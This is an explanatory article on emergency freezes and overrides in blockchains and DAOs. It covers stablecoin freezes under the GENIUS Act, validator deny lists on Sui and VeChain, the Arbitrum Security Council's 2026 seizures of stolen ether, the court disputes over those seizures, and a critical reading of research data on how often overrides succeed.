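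To issue a stablecoin under the GENIUS Act of July 2025, the main US stablecoin law, an issuer must have the technical means and procedures to block or freeze transactions that break the law. It must also obey lawful orders from a court or an authorized federal agency to freeze, seize or destroy tokens. These orders must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. US trading platforms may offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin only if that issuer can and will obey such orders. The Act takes effect by January 2027 at the latest.

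These rules settle whether a regulated issuer should have an override, but they still allow the inconsistency that Fischer criticized. The Act specifies what an issuer must do when it receives an order, but gives much less guidance on the first hour after a theft, when no order exists and the thieves are already swapping tokens. If the issuer waits for a judge, it may act too late to save anything, but to act alone it has to decide within minutes whose money to block.

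A person whose tokens the issuer blocks by mistake has to persuade the issuer to unblock them or go to court. Santi described two lawsuits in New York against Tether. Conduit, a payment company, says it has been unable to use $2.76 million since September 2025. Tether referred the company to the Brazilian police, but Conduit says the police had never targeted its address. Two Thai businessmen are challenging a freeze of $42.4 million, which they say began before any court had issued a warrant. Tether disputes the claims, and no judge had ruled when Santi wrote in November 2026.

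Santi also cites the analytics company BlockSec, which found that Tether had later unblocked 3.6% of the addresses it froze in 2025. The figure could be low because Tether rarely freezes addresses by mistake, or because it rarely corrects the mistakes it makes.

Santi argued that issuers also have a financial reason to keep tokens frozen. They invest the dollars behind each token and keep the interest, so at a yield of about 4%, $3 billion in frozen tokens earns them roughly $300,000 a day. But issuers earn the same interest on unfrozen tokens, so a freeze adds to their income only if the holder would otherwise have redeemed the tokens for dollars. This makes the incentive weaker than the full $300,000 a day would be. It is strongest in disputes like the two in New York, where owners want their money back.

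### Freezing accounts across a whole chain

On many chains, validators do the work that miners did on Ethereum in 2016. They stake the chain's own tokens for the right to approve transactions. If enough of them refuse transactions from an address, its owner cannot send any token from it on that chain.

In November 2025 the exchange Bybit (2025) published the results of a search for this ability in 166 networks. It found that 16 could already freeze funds and that another 19 could do so after fairly small changes to their software. Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues* listed the 16 by type:

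| Type of freeze | Where the blacklist is | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | In the chain's public software | BNB Chain, Chiliz, Viction, XDC Network, VeChain |
| Configuration file | In private files on the validators' computers | Harmony, HAVAH, Aptos, Supra, EOS, Oasis, WAX, Sui, Linea, Waves |
| On-chain contract | In a smart contract on the chain | Huobi Eco Chain |

The type of blacklist affects how much outsiders can learn. Anyone can read a hardcoded list, but if the list is in a configuration file, the public code may show that validators can block addresses but not which ones they have blocked.

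Bybit's researchers built an AI-assisted tool that scanned each network's code for blacklists, transaction filters and settings that operators can change while the chain runs. People then checked each case, which should remove most false alarms but would not catch a freezing function that the tool missed.

The group of 19 is less meaningful. Armin Reiter of A31 Labs told Protos that any blockchain can add a freeze if its validators or miners accept the change. Ethereum appears in neither group, despite the 2016 fork.

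Bybit also has an interest in the subject. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from it in February 2025, the biggest theft in crypto's history up to then, according to Hacken's *Bybit Hack Investigation*. Bybit therefore benefits when chains can freeze stolen funds. It also openly holds its customers' money, so it benefits from evidence that supposedly decentralized competitors have central controls. Bybit called for chains to disclose these powers, not to remove them. Readers can check its claims about public code, so its interest matters more when judging how it presented the findings.

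VeChain rejected the report as "clickbait" and "factually incorrect". It said that after a theft of about $6.6 million in 2019, its community approved a one-time blocklist and validators refused transactions from the listed addresses. It also said that the code allows this only after a community vote, and that nobody has the power to seize funds or freeze them unilaterally.

Most of this dispute is about authority. VeChain confirmed that its software contains checks that can make chosen assets immovable, which is a freeze by any ordinary definition, but it objects that no administrator can switch those checks on. Elem and Talmon's classification fits both points, because it records the VeChain blocklist as an account-level action taken through a governance process. VeChain's claim that nobody seized the funds is weaker, because the community also approved the destruction of 727 million of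 the chain's tokens, which deprived the accused thief of them as a seizure would have.

### Sui and Cetus

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators froze about $162 million before the attacker could move it. *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*, a commentary published by wublock, explains that they could act so fast because Sui's software already had a "deny list" that blocks any transaction involving a listed address. Without it, Cetus would have had to contact 113 validators one by one, and the money would have been gone.

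The validators coordinated with the Sui Foundation, which supports the chain's development, and changed a configuration file. Blockworks reported that the change required neither a vote nor a protocol upgrade. Mysten Labs, the company that created Sui, then proposed code that would let a chosen recovery transaction skip the signature check. It withdrew the proposal within hours after the community objected.

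Cetus then asked for a vote. The Sui Foundation set the rules:

- Validators voted yes, no or abstain, with votes weighted by stake.
- The Foundation's own stake did not count.
- More than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, and yes had to outweigh no.

Under these rules, slightly more than a quarter of the stake could have approved the recovery. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed early, on 29 May. Ordinary holders could take part only by moving their stake to a validator they agreed with.

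The upgrade let one address act as the attacker's two addresses, but only for two transactions that the developers specified in advance. Those transactions sent the money to a 4-of-6 multisig in which Cetus, the Foundation and the auditing company OtterSec each held two keys. OtterSec was supposed to check every payment against the published recovery plan, but Cetus and the Foundation together held enough keys to make payments without it. The Foundation promised to sign only if the other signers could not.

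In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson compared the vote with Ethereum's in 2016. In both cases, holders of a large majority of the voting stake agreed to move stolen money without a signature from the account that held it. But on Ethereum the attempt to freeze the money had failed, so the vote decided whether anyone would intervene at all. Sui's validators had frozen the funds days before they voted. A "no" vote would have stopped the recovery, but the ballot had no option to lift the freeze.

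The broad vote therefore gives the recovery some legitimacy but does little to justify the freeze. The commentary wublock published objected to the lack of transparent governance and clear criteria, and said users deserved better than a misleading "fully decentralized" label. The deny list was in the software before the theft, so the power to freeze was not secret, but users who relied on the label would have had no reason to expect it.

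### Freezes that do not hold

Some chains cannot block a single account, or choose a broader measure instead. About two hours into the Balancer theft, Berachain's validators stopped their entire chain because its exchange ran on Balancer's code. This blocked all users, including the thieves. The validators then used a hard fork to recover $12.86 million, according to Rekt.

A narrower freeze can leave some assets in an account movable. After the same theft, Sonic Labs froze the attacker's addresses on the Sonic chain, which it develops. The attacker still moved about $3 million to a new address. The security company GoPlus, cited by Protos, found that the freeze covered only Sonic's native token, not the other tokens in the account.

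According to Rekt's record of the transactions, the attacker got around the freeze by using the stolen tokens' "permit" function. This function lets an owner authorize a transfer by signing a message, which a second address can submit to collect the tokens, so the frozen address never has to send a transaction. The attacker exchanged the tokens for a form of bitcoin and moved the proceeds to Ethereum, out of Sonic's reach. Even if Sonic Labs had truthfully told its users that it could freeze a thief's account, they would have expected more protection than they got.

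## Emergency councils and token votes

The freeze on Sonic failed because it covered one token and left the others in the account usable. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a layer 2, can avoid that problem by replacing the chain's core contracts, which lets it move assets out of any account without the owner's key. Holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB, elect the council and vote on less urgent changes through the Arbitrum DAO. In 2026 the council twice took stolen assets out of a thief's account and left the DAO to decide who should have them.

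### Nine signatures out of twelve

The council has 12 members, and nine must sign before it can act. Four members are enough to block an action, because only eight are left to sign:

members needed to block = 12 − 9 + 1 = 4

The four might be honest members who disagree with a rescue, fear a lawsuit, have lost their keys or sleep through the alert. If the threshold were seven signatures, blocking would take six members, but an attacker would need only seven keys. The two numbers always add up to 13 for a council of this size, so raising the threshold makes the council harder to capture but easier to paralyse. Arbitrum's threshold gives more protection against capture than against paralysis.

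The council repaired software before it first took money from a thief. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), the foundation, which supports the DAO, told council members about a bug at 12:23 pm one day in October 2025, and they finished an upgrade by 2:30 pm. The council can evidently collect nine signatures in about two hours.

### The April 2026 freeze

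KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by staked ether. People move rsETH between chains through a bridge, which should release tokens on one chain only after destroying the same number on another. On 18 April 2026 an attacker made the bridge release 116,500 rsETH on Ethereum without destroying any on the chain Unichain. This attack exposed Aave to bad debt because the attacker used most of the rsETH as collateral there to borrow about 83,500 tokens that represent ether. These figures appear in Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP) to the Arbitrum DAO. Some of the proceeds, 30,765.67 ETH worth about $71 million, reached Arbitrum.

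The council took that ether at 11:26 pm Eastern Time on 21 April (03:26 UTC on 22 April), according to its own account, the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* also gives the date as 21 April.

The ether was on Arbitrum, but the council made its change on Ethereum, in a contract called the Inbox. The Inbox passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum and tells Arbitrum which address sent each one. The council did three things in a single transaction:

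1. It upgraded the Inbox to add a function, "sendUnsignedTransactionOverride", that could name any address as the sender.
2. It used the function to send a message that appeared to come from the thief's address and transferred the ether to a new address ending in 0DA0.
3. It restored the Inbox's original code.

Because the three steps happened together, nobody else could use the new function, and the thief had no time to react. Anyone who read the Inbox's code the day before or the day after would have found nothing unusual. The council announced what it had done and published its transactions, unlike whoever restored clean code at Bent Finance to hide a theft.

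Developers whom the post calls "Arbitrum contributors" wrote the code, and the council checked it before signing. The post also promised that only a further action by Arbitrum's governance could release the ether, but any nine council members could still have upgraded the Inbox and moved the ether again without a vote.

### Thanks for the rescue, doubts about the power

Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum thanked the council. One described the council as a feature everyone knew about, and Arbitrum does publish who the members are. But a user could know that the council can upgrade contracts without knowing that it can send transactions from other people's accounts. A user had to understand what the Inbox does to work that out in advance.

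Robby Greenfield, who also supported the rescue, objected that the council's power was not limited to rescues. The council had removed the impersonation function, but nothing prevented it from adding the function again for another purpose. Greenfield asked for a written rule on when the council may do this, and for milestones after which it would lose the ability. Another reply praised the council for acting within a narrow scope. The council's power covers the whole chain, even though it acted on only one account in this case.

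Other members pointed out that Arbitrum had published no criteria for such an action. They wanted to know what justifies bypassing a vote, who may ask the council to intervene and what it must report afterwards. One member had the impression that the authorities had requested the freeze. The council mentioned no request in its post, so voters could not tell whether it had acted on its own judgement or somebody else's.

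The post also has no timeline. Greenfield wrote that the council froze the money within hours, but more than three days passed between the theft and the freeze. Another member suggested that a delay of days would be a reason to review how the council watches for trouble and how many signatures it needs. The council could still freeze the ether on the fourth day only because the thief had not moved it.

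Greenfield contrasted Arbitrum's council with Aave, where token votes could not change the lending rules before the damage spread. That comparison omits Aave's emergency guardian, which froze the affected markets within hours. Both systems had a slow vote and a fast override, but Aave's guardian could only restrict markets, while Arbitrum's council could take the money back.

### Rival claims to the ether

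On 25 April Aave Labs, the company that develops Aave, asked the DAO to release the ether. KelpDAO and three other affected organizations joined the request. The ether would go to a 3-of-4 multisig and help restore the backing of rsETH. The proposal put the shortfall at about 76,127 rsETH, but it appears larger based on the proposal's own figures. Holders on other chains had claims to 152,577 rsETH against 40,373 in reserve, a gap of 112,204.

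A release of this kind requires the DAO's slowest procedure, which Aave Labs expected to take about 49 days:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Forum discussion | 7 |
| Non-binding poll, or "temperature check" | 7 |
| Delay before voting | 3 |
| Binding vote | 14 |
| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 |
| Passing the result to Ethereum | about 7 |
| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 |

The council had needed only one transaction to take the ether. The difference in speed is deliberate, because a thief could move stolen funds before a seven-week process ended, while a decision about ownership should not be rushed. But the delay makes a temporary freeze costly for the victims. Aave's users continued to owe interest on loans they could not easily close, and several delegates (people who vote with tokens that others have assigned to them) asked for a faster process.

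Delegates also disagreed about who should benefit. One wanted Arbitrum's users to recover everything before anyone else received a share, because no other chain had rescued any money. Others replied that the ether had never belonged to Arbitrum's treasury, so Arbitrum's users had no special claim. The council's emergency powers included no rule for how the DAO should divide the recovered ether.

Aave Labs promised to cover, without limit, any legal costs and damages from the freeze or the release. The promise protected the Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, the company that builds Arbitrum. It covered gross negligence but not fraud or wilful misconduct. Delegates would have to rely on the Foundation's insurance, which Aave Labs would then reimburse. If the insurer refused to pay, delegates would have no direct claim against Aave Labs. One council member who also voted as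 a delegate openly separated the two roles, but still had a personal interest in a proposal that protected the council.

On 1 May, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO". One of the lawyers, Charlie Gerstein, pasted its text into the proposal's forum thread, *[Constitutional] AIP*. Under New York law, such a notice forbids anyone holding a debtor's property from transferring it, and disobeying it is contempt of court. The judgments listed in the notice total about $877 million before interest. Investigators had publicly attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team, so the creditors argued that the ether belonged to North Korea and should go to them.

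A delegate answered in the thread that a thief never acquires ownership of stolen goods. Gerstein replied in court that this was fraud, not theft, arguing that the attackers had deceived Aave's lending markets with worthless collateral and had therefore gained legal title to what they borrowed (cryptonewz, 2026). Aave Labs had stressed, as reassurance, that nobody compromised its contracts. That statement also fits the creditors' account, in which Aave's code worked as designed and lent out the ether. The person who signed as The DAO's attacker in 2016 made a similar appeal to what the code allowed, but this time a court has to consider the argument.

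Aave LLC, the US arm of Aave Labs, filed an emergency motion on 4 May. It asked the judge, Margaret Garnett, to cancel the notice or make the creditors post a bond of at least $300 million, according to yyctrader's *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*. Garnett asked for more argument because Aave had not adequately explained how its losses would compound, according to Cointelegraph's *NY judge pushes back hearing for Aave's bid to unfreeze $71M*. The case for urgency was weaker because DeFi United, a relief fund organized by the affected protocols, had secured more than $300 million by 30 April, as Travers Smith noted, and the whole theft came to $292 million.

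Meanwhile the temperature check passed with 90.96% support. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported this as approval, but a temperature check cannot move money. On the same day, 8 May, the court changed the notice to let the DAO hold a binding vote on one transfer, to a wallet that Aave LLC controls. People who voted or took part would not be in contempt. The restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer, so Aave LLC could not spend it until the court agreed.

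Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), an amended version dated 11 May, replaced the 3-of-4 multisig with that wallet. One company would hold the ether under a court's supervision, instead of four organizations holding it jointly. A vote against the amended proposal would leave the ether where it was. Neither outcome would settle who owned it, so The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move USD71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* called the order procedural.

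L2BEAT, which rates layer 2s, voted in favour through its governance team. In the thread *[Constitutional] AIP*, the team wrote that no court had compelled the DAO and that it had freely chosen the most reasonable path. That is true in the narrow sense that delegates could have voted no, but the restraining notice had put anyone who carried out the original plan at risk of contempt, and the order protected voters only if the ether went to Aave LLC. Another delegate called this the most viable option because of the restraining notice.

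At least a few delegates closely examined the transaction they were asked to approve. One asked Offchain Labs to publish the source code of the contract that would carry out the transfer, which it did. Another noticed that the transaction would send 0.05 ETH less than the proposal stated, a difference of about $100 in a transfer of $65 million. The difference covered the network fee, which could come only from the frozen account.

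The binding vote closed on 28 May, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *26 May, 2026* (2026). While it was still open, the council had to protect the DAO's ability to carry out such votes. The Foundation had learned of a flaw that let anyone send a message from Arbitrum to Ethereum and strip the bridge of its right to deliver the DAO's decisions. The council blocked that message on 24 May, about 66 hours after it heard of the problem. The message would have had to wait seven days, so the council had time to act. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council's report of 24 May, records when members received the warning, when the code was ready and when they signed. The council could have given the same details about the April freeze.

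The flaw also makes it harder to say that the DAO has authority over its council. An outsider could have cut the DAO off from its own chain, and only the council could have restored the connection quickly.

### The same method after the Binance theft

Aave Labs had described the April release as a one-time measure. Six months later, after the Binance theft, the council used the same method again, temporarily upgrading the Inbox and moving 8,425.997 ETH and 74,559,805.2 ARB out of an address linked to the theft. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) dates the action to 30 October, while other reports date it to 29 October. Both dates are correct because the action took place at 08:08 on 30 October in Hong Kong, when it was still the evening of 29 October in New York.

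The council acted within about a day of the theft, compared with more than three days in April. The developers already had working code, which may have helped. Brooks (2026) wrote in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* that the recovery raised fresh questions about who controls upgrades. These questions had already come up in the DAO in May, when a delegate who voted for the court-authorized transfer to Aave LLC asked for a standing policy on frozen assets.

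Binance asked for the assets on 5 November. Its proposal would upgrade the Inbox once more, send the assets to a recovery address and remove the temporary function, all in one action. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the terms. Binance had already covered its customers' losses from an emergency fund and its own money, and wanted the assets as reimbursement. Before the binding vote, three Binance companies would sign agreements to jointly protect the Foundation, Offchain Labs and the council's members against legal claims, again without a limit. Binance would stop the process if a court restricted the transfer.

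Two releases with nearly the same indemnity begin to look like a custom. The indemnity is meant to address a fear, dating from The DAO, that keyholders could be sued whatever they did. But the victim has to provide it, and few victims can offer an unlimited guarantee. Even with an equally good claim, a person who lost $50,000 can't protect everyone who approves a release the way a large exchange or lending company can.

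The delay also exposed the victims to a fall in ether's price, which no indemnity covers. The frozen ether was worth about $19 million at the prices Basis Desk showed on 2 November. By 1 December ether had fallen 24%, reducing the frozen coins' value to about $14.4 million. The victims might have kept their ether anyway, but the freeze left them unable to sell.

This case also went to court, in Abu Dhabi's financial centre, the ADGM. In November the court granted Binance a worldwide freezing order covering $6.5 billion. At a hearing on 1 December, Judge William Stone approved a six-week deadline for 11 defendants to hand over assets. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that Binance's barrister also told the judge the company had an agreement in principle with the Arbitrum Foundation. Binance must keep whatever it receives separate from its own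 holdings until ownership is settled or the court gives new instructions, so it can't simply use the money to refill its emergency fund.

The DAO was still voting when the Foundation reached this agreement. On 2 December the proposal reached quorum, the minimum number of votes that makes a result valid, with 160.6 million ARB in favour and 150 million required. Voting was due to close on 4 December, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). A successful vote starts a delay of at least 18 days, so the assets could not move before 22 December.

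Releasing the frozen 74.6 million ARB would also affect later votes. Under rules described by 品傳媒, the quorum for a proposal of this kind is half of all ARB that holders have delegated for voting, with a minimum of 150 million and a maximum of 450 million. The frozen tokens equal about half of the minimum. If Binance received and delegated them, it could become one of the most powerful voters in the DAO that had just decided its claim.

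### How few voters can carry a vote

Whether a token vote spreads control depends on how the votes are distributed. A useful measure is the smallest number of voters who can pass a proposal by agreeing among themselves. To find it, rank the voters from largest to smallest and add up their votes until two conditions hold:

total of the top k voters > half of the votes cast, and total of the top k voters ≥ quorum

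The answer is the smallest k that meets both conditions. Suppose a DAO has 100 tokens. Holder A has 30, B has 15, C has 10, and 45 other people have one each. We can ignore the quorum for now.

| Who votes | Votes cast | Smallest group that can win |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | A, B and C, with 55 |
| A, B, C and 15 small holders | 70 | A and B, with 45 |
| A and 20 small holders | 50 | A alone, with 30 |
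| Everyone, after the 45 small holders delegate to D | 100 | D and A, with 75 |

In this example, the number of people needed to win a vote falls from three to one as turnout drops, even though nobody buys or sells a token. A quorum of 40 votes in favour would stop A from winning alone, but A and B could still win together. Delegation brings the small holders' tokens back into the vote, but it also lets two people outvote everyone else. It gives the small holders a say if D follows their wishes, but they lose that say if they never check what D does.

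For evidence from real DAOs, the European Central Bank published a working paper on Aave, MakerDAO (a lending protocol that issues a stablecoin), Ampleforth and Uniswap. The data come from late 2022 and mid-2023, so they describe these organizations as they were more than three years ago. The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* reports the main findings:

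- In all four, the 100 largest holders had more than 80% of the voting tokens.
- The five largest had about half at Aave and Uniswap, and about 36% at MakerDAO.
- These shares hardly changed between October 2022 and May 2023.

However, token holdings are a poor guide to votes. Addresses linked to Uniswap, such as its treasury and its founders, held 43% of its tokens, and a treasury may not vote. Exchanges held 16% of Aave's tokens and 19% of Ampleforth's, but the data do not distinguish an exchange's own tokens from its customers'. Binance was the largest exchange holder in all four DAOs, with between 2% and 15% of the supply. A single exchange address may represent thousands of customers who never vote, or one company that could vote with the tokens it holds.

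Most of the busiest voters were delegates. At Uniswap, the top 18 held more than half of the delegated votes, so k in the measure above was at most 18 even if every delegate voted. Lower turnout would have made k smaller, unless more votes were needed to reach the quorum. Uniswap's top voter was a16z, a venture capital firm, with votes from 125 holders by the end of the study, up from 100. At Aave, the protocol's own smart contracts ranked first.

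The researchers could not identify many of the 68 leading voters (between a third and nearly half), so any count of voters is uncertain. One person may control several addresses, which would make the number of people deciding smaller than the count. An address may also belong to a club or company whose members argue before they vote. Some of the identified addresses belonged to such groups, including university blockchain societies.

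The study shows that a few voters could decide these questions together, but not that they did so against everyone else's wishes. Of the 248 proposals classified, 28% concerned risk settings such as borrowing limits, and 23% concerned which assets to list. Many token holders may be glad to leave such technical work to a few specialists, but those specialists would still have enough votes to decide proposals that affected their own interests.

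The Defiant notes that company shareholders also vote rarely and leave much of the power to a few regular participants. But shareholders have protections that most DAOs lack, including duties of loyalty and disclosure rules. The researchers also argued that the four protocols fall well short of being "fully decentralized", which EU crypto law requires for a service to be exempt.

Turnout can mislead, as Arbitrum's votes show. More than 1,600 addresses had backed the April release with two days of the temperature check remaining, but the number of addresses does not measure voting weight. A few large delegates could have provided most of the 90.96%, with the other addresses adding almost nothing. The November proposal reached quorum only because the requirement was at its minimum of 150 million ARB, which implies that holders had delegated no more than about 300 million for voting.

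### Control outside the vote

A DAO's vote can directly change a smart contract, but not anything that a company or foundation owns. Most people reach a protocol through a website, and whoever owns the web address decides what appears there. The owner can hide a token, block visitors from a country or add a fee without changing the contracts. A skilled user can still call the contracts directly, but everyone else depends on the website. If a DAO has a dispute with the company that owns its trademark, token holders can fund another website, but they may have to rename the product.

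Many projects divide these assets between a DAO and a company usually called "Labs". The Defiant reported that several projects were questioning this arrangement and that disputes had broken out at some of the protocols in the ECB study. Token holders can vote to instruct the company, but it will comply only if a contract or court requires it to, or if complying is in its own interest. A prudent buyer of voting tokens would check who owns the website and the name, and who can upgrade the code.

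Foundations have a different kind of power because they can sign agreements and appear in court. In both of the council's documented repairs, the Arbitrum Foundation told members about the problem. The council checks what it receives, but whoever brings it a case and writes the code has already decided which emergencies it will consider. After the New York order, the Foundation advised delegates in the Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP* thread to continue with the vote. In Abu Dhabi, it went further and agreed to terms with Binance before the vote closed.

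The Foundation had good reasons to do so, since a court was pursuing it rather than the thousands of people who hold ARB. It also could not deliver the assets by itself, because moving them requires either the DAO or nine council members. But if token holders rejected a transfer the Foundation had accepted in court, it would have to break its agreement or ask the council to override the vote.

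## How often overrides are used, and how well they work

Arbitrum's Security Council twice took assets back from a thief in 2026, but well-known rescues are a poor guide to how well overrides usually work, because failed attempts attract less attention. Elem and Talmon collected records of 705 incidents. By their count, somebody used an override in about one in five of the attacks where one could have helped, and saved about a third of the money at stake in those cases. Their data are much weaker evidence about which kind of override works best.

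### From 705 incidents to 52

The incidents date from 2016 to 2026. The project's website, Legitimate Intervention Framework, lists about 450 from the De.Fi Rekt database, 282 from Rekt's reports, about 200 from DeFiHackLabs, which tracks the technical details of attacks, and 30 from an academic study. These figures add up to more than 705, presumably because the sources overlap. The researchers then excluded the cases in which they thought no override could have helped.

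| Group | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 705 | $78.81 billion |
| Economic collapses, such as those of the Terra currency and the exchange FTX | 10 | $61.80 billion |
| Other cases out of reach, such as phishing and frauds by a project's own team | 94 | $7.41 billion |
| Attacks where an override could have applied | 601 | $9.60 billion |
| Attacks where somebody used one (part of the 601) | 130 | $7.51 billion |

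The researchers found the 130 uses by searching forum posts, governance proposals and reports written after the attacks. In 52 cases they could establish who acted, how long it took, how far the override reached and how much it saved. If a case fitted several categories, they classified it by its main mechanism.

The 130 cases make up 22% of the eligible attacks but 78% of the eligible losses, so people use overrides mostly in large thefts, or at least document those uses better. The overrides saved $2.51 billion, a third of the $7.51 billion in losses from those cases. The success rate on the website is lower, at 26%, because it is the same savings divided by the $9.60 billion in losses from all eligible attacks, including those where nobody intervened.

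An "eligible" attack is one that an override could have reduced, even if the protocol didn't have one. The 22% therefore doesn't distinguish protocols that had an override and didn't use it from protocols that never had one. Zhou and colleagues' *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between 2018 and 2022, separates these groups. Of 183 victims, 87 had a pause function, and 51 of those (59%) used it within 48 hours of the attack.

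The true rate across all attacks may be below 22%, because Elem and Talmon's sources seem to have missed many small thefts, where an override is less likely. In *Pricing the DeFi Tail*, Bundi (2026) merged seven public sources and counted 1,075 loss events since 2020, with total losses of $9.45 billion and a median of $0.5 million. Elem and Talmon's 601 eligible attacks had a similar total but a median of $2.4 million. The two counts are not fully comparable, because Bundi's includes frauds by insiders and the 601 exclude them.

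### Totals that disagree

The authors' forum post, *Legitimate Overrides*, gives 137 interventions instead of 130. The Legitimate Intervention Framework explains that 130 were responses to exploits and that it tracks seven proactive cases separately. This does not quite settle the matter, because the paper describes its 130 as already including proactive measures. Other figures also vary:

| Measure | Figures in the paper | Different figures in the post or on the website |
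|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 2016 | 2014 |
| Overrides used | 130 | 137, or 157 successful ones |
| Median time for delegated bodies | 60–90 minutes | 4 hours |
| Money saved by delegated bodies | $0.88 billion | $1.10 billion |
| Average success of keyholders | 38.0% and 39.1% | 67.6% |
| Average success of votes | 87.8% and 73.2% | 77% |

The number of successful uses cannot exceed the total number of uses. The Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Mechanisms of Intervention* gives the figure of 157 as 26.1% of the 601 eligible attacks. The share of eligible money saved is also 26.1%, so somebody may have calculated 157 by applying that percentage to the number of attacks.

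The forum post also reports that the success rate rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 82.5% in 2025. The website gives the same two percentages for a different comparison, in which overrides that took more than 24 hours saved 10.9% and those that took less than an hour saved 82.5%. Two different comparisons are very unlikely to produce the same pair of numbers, so neither the improvement over time nor the size of the effect of speed is safe to rely on until the researchers explain the match.

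The post's headline comparison also contains an error. It reports that people tried to protect 80.6% of the money at risk and recovered 26.5%. The difference is about $5.2 billion, but the post gives it as $7.7 billion, which is roughly the whole amount they tried to protect.

### Speed and success by authority

For the 52 well-documented cases, the paper's revised results are:

| Authority | Cases | Median time to contain the attack | Average success |
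|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated bodies | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Votes | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

Success is the share of the money at risk that an override saved, averaged over the cases in each row. According to the website, most overrides save either more than 80% or less than 20%, so a success rate of 38% does not describe a typical case.

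The order of the times is believable, since a few people can sign a transaction sooner than thousands can vote. The order of the success rates seems to suggest that slower responses work better, but the five votes dealt with a different kind of problem:

- Ethereum's 2016 fork after the theft from The DAO: 100%
- the fork of Gnosis Chain, another blockchain affected by the Balancer theft: 100%
- MakerDAO's response when the stablecoin USDC fell below one dollar in March 2023: 100%
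- the Sui vote on money stolen from Cetus: 73%
- VeChain's blocklist: 66%

These scores average 87.8%, a figure that Elem and Talmon's slides for a March 2026 talk label "5 cases, mixed recovery/hybrid". In at least three of the cases, something else had stopped the thief before the vote finished. A waiting period held The DAO's ether, an earlier freeze held the money on Gnosis Chain, and Sui's validators had blocked the attacker's addresses. Sui's 73% is close to the share of the stolen money that the validators had already frozen. MakerDAO's vote did not respond to a theft. The average shows that a vote can decide what happens to money that can't move, but not that a vote can stop an attack.

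The groups are also so small that one case can change a result. An earlier version, parts of which remain in the paper, had six votes with an average of 73.2%. Adding a sixth vote that scored zero to the five above gives exactly that average, so moving one failure to another group seems to have raised the average for votes by almost 15 points. The average for delegated bodies rose from 48.6% to 54.4% when their group grew from eight cases to nine, which fits adding one complete success.

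The website's claim about speed does not fit these results well either. The Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Efficiency & Success* reports that overrides had an average success of 82.5% in the first hour after detection (the "golden hour"), 38.1% between one and 24 hours, and 10.9% after that. Half of the keyholders' cases took about 30 minutes or less. If those had averaged 82.5%, the keyholders' overall average would be at least 41%, even if every slower case had saved nothing. The reported average is 38.0%. The five votes took days or weeks, so their average should be around 10.9%, but it is 87.8%. The two analyses may cover different cases, but readers cannot combine them into one account of how speed affects success.

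Even a consistent link between speed and success would not prove that speed was the cause. Some attacks unfold slowly enough for anybody to stop them, while others finish in one transaction. The website gives the average success of interventions against bridge attacks as 0%, because the thieves drain everything at once. To compare authorities fairly, researchers would need similar attacks on protocols that differed mainly in who held the override. The closest documented comparison is between Balancer's v5 and v6 pools, which differed in whether they could be paused rather than in who could pause them.

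### Another measure of speed

In *SoK*, Zhou and colleagues found that only one of the 51 protocols that paused did so within an hour, and 24 more took up to six hours. The median response time was therefore just over six hours, compared with about 30 minutes for Elem and Talmon's keyholders.

Part of the gap arises because Zhou and colleagues measured from the start of the attack, whereas Elem and Talmon measured from the first credible alert. After thieves took about $625 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022, nobody noticed for six days, and measuring from the first alert leaves those days out. Elem and Talmon also inferred many of their times from blockchain records and voting timetables, and the cases with good records may be those that somebody was watching closely. But monitoring has also improved since 2022, as the pause at Balancer within about 20 minutes shows.

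Zhou and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of harm, measured by the money lost and the fall in the token's price. Harm was lower where the protocol reacted more strongly, which they judged by how long it took to pause and whether it disclosed the attack. They found no strong evidence that audits and simply having a pause function reduced harm (p = 0.21). This fits the idea that a pause function does little good unless someone uses it quickly, though the sample is small.

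### Narrow and broad overrides

Elem and Talmon predicted that narrow overrides would contain attacks about as well as broad ones while disturbing fewer bystanders. They compared overrides of accounts and modules with overrides of protocols and whole networks:

| Measure | Account or module | Protocol or network |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 43.5% | 40.4% |
| Median success | 25.8% | 10.0% |
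| Median time | 90 minutes | 114 minutes |

The difference between the averages is small enough to be due to chance. Success could vary by about 40 percentage points from case to case if most overrides save nearly everything or nearly nothing. With that much variation and, say, 20 cases in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of around 13 points, four times the one observed.

The comparison also appears to leave out overrides of a single token, such as a stablecoin issuer's freeze. Weighting the three authority groups by size gives an average success of about 45.6% for all 52 cases, which is higher than the figure in either column. The missing cases must then have done better than average, which is some evidence that issuers' freezes work relatively well.

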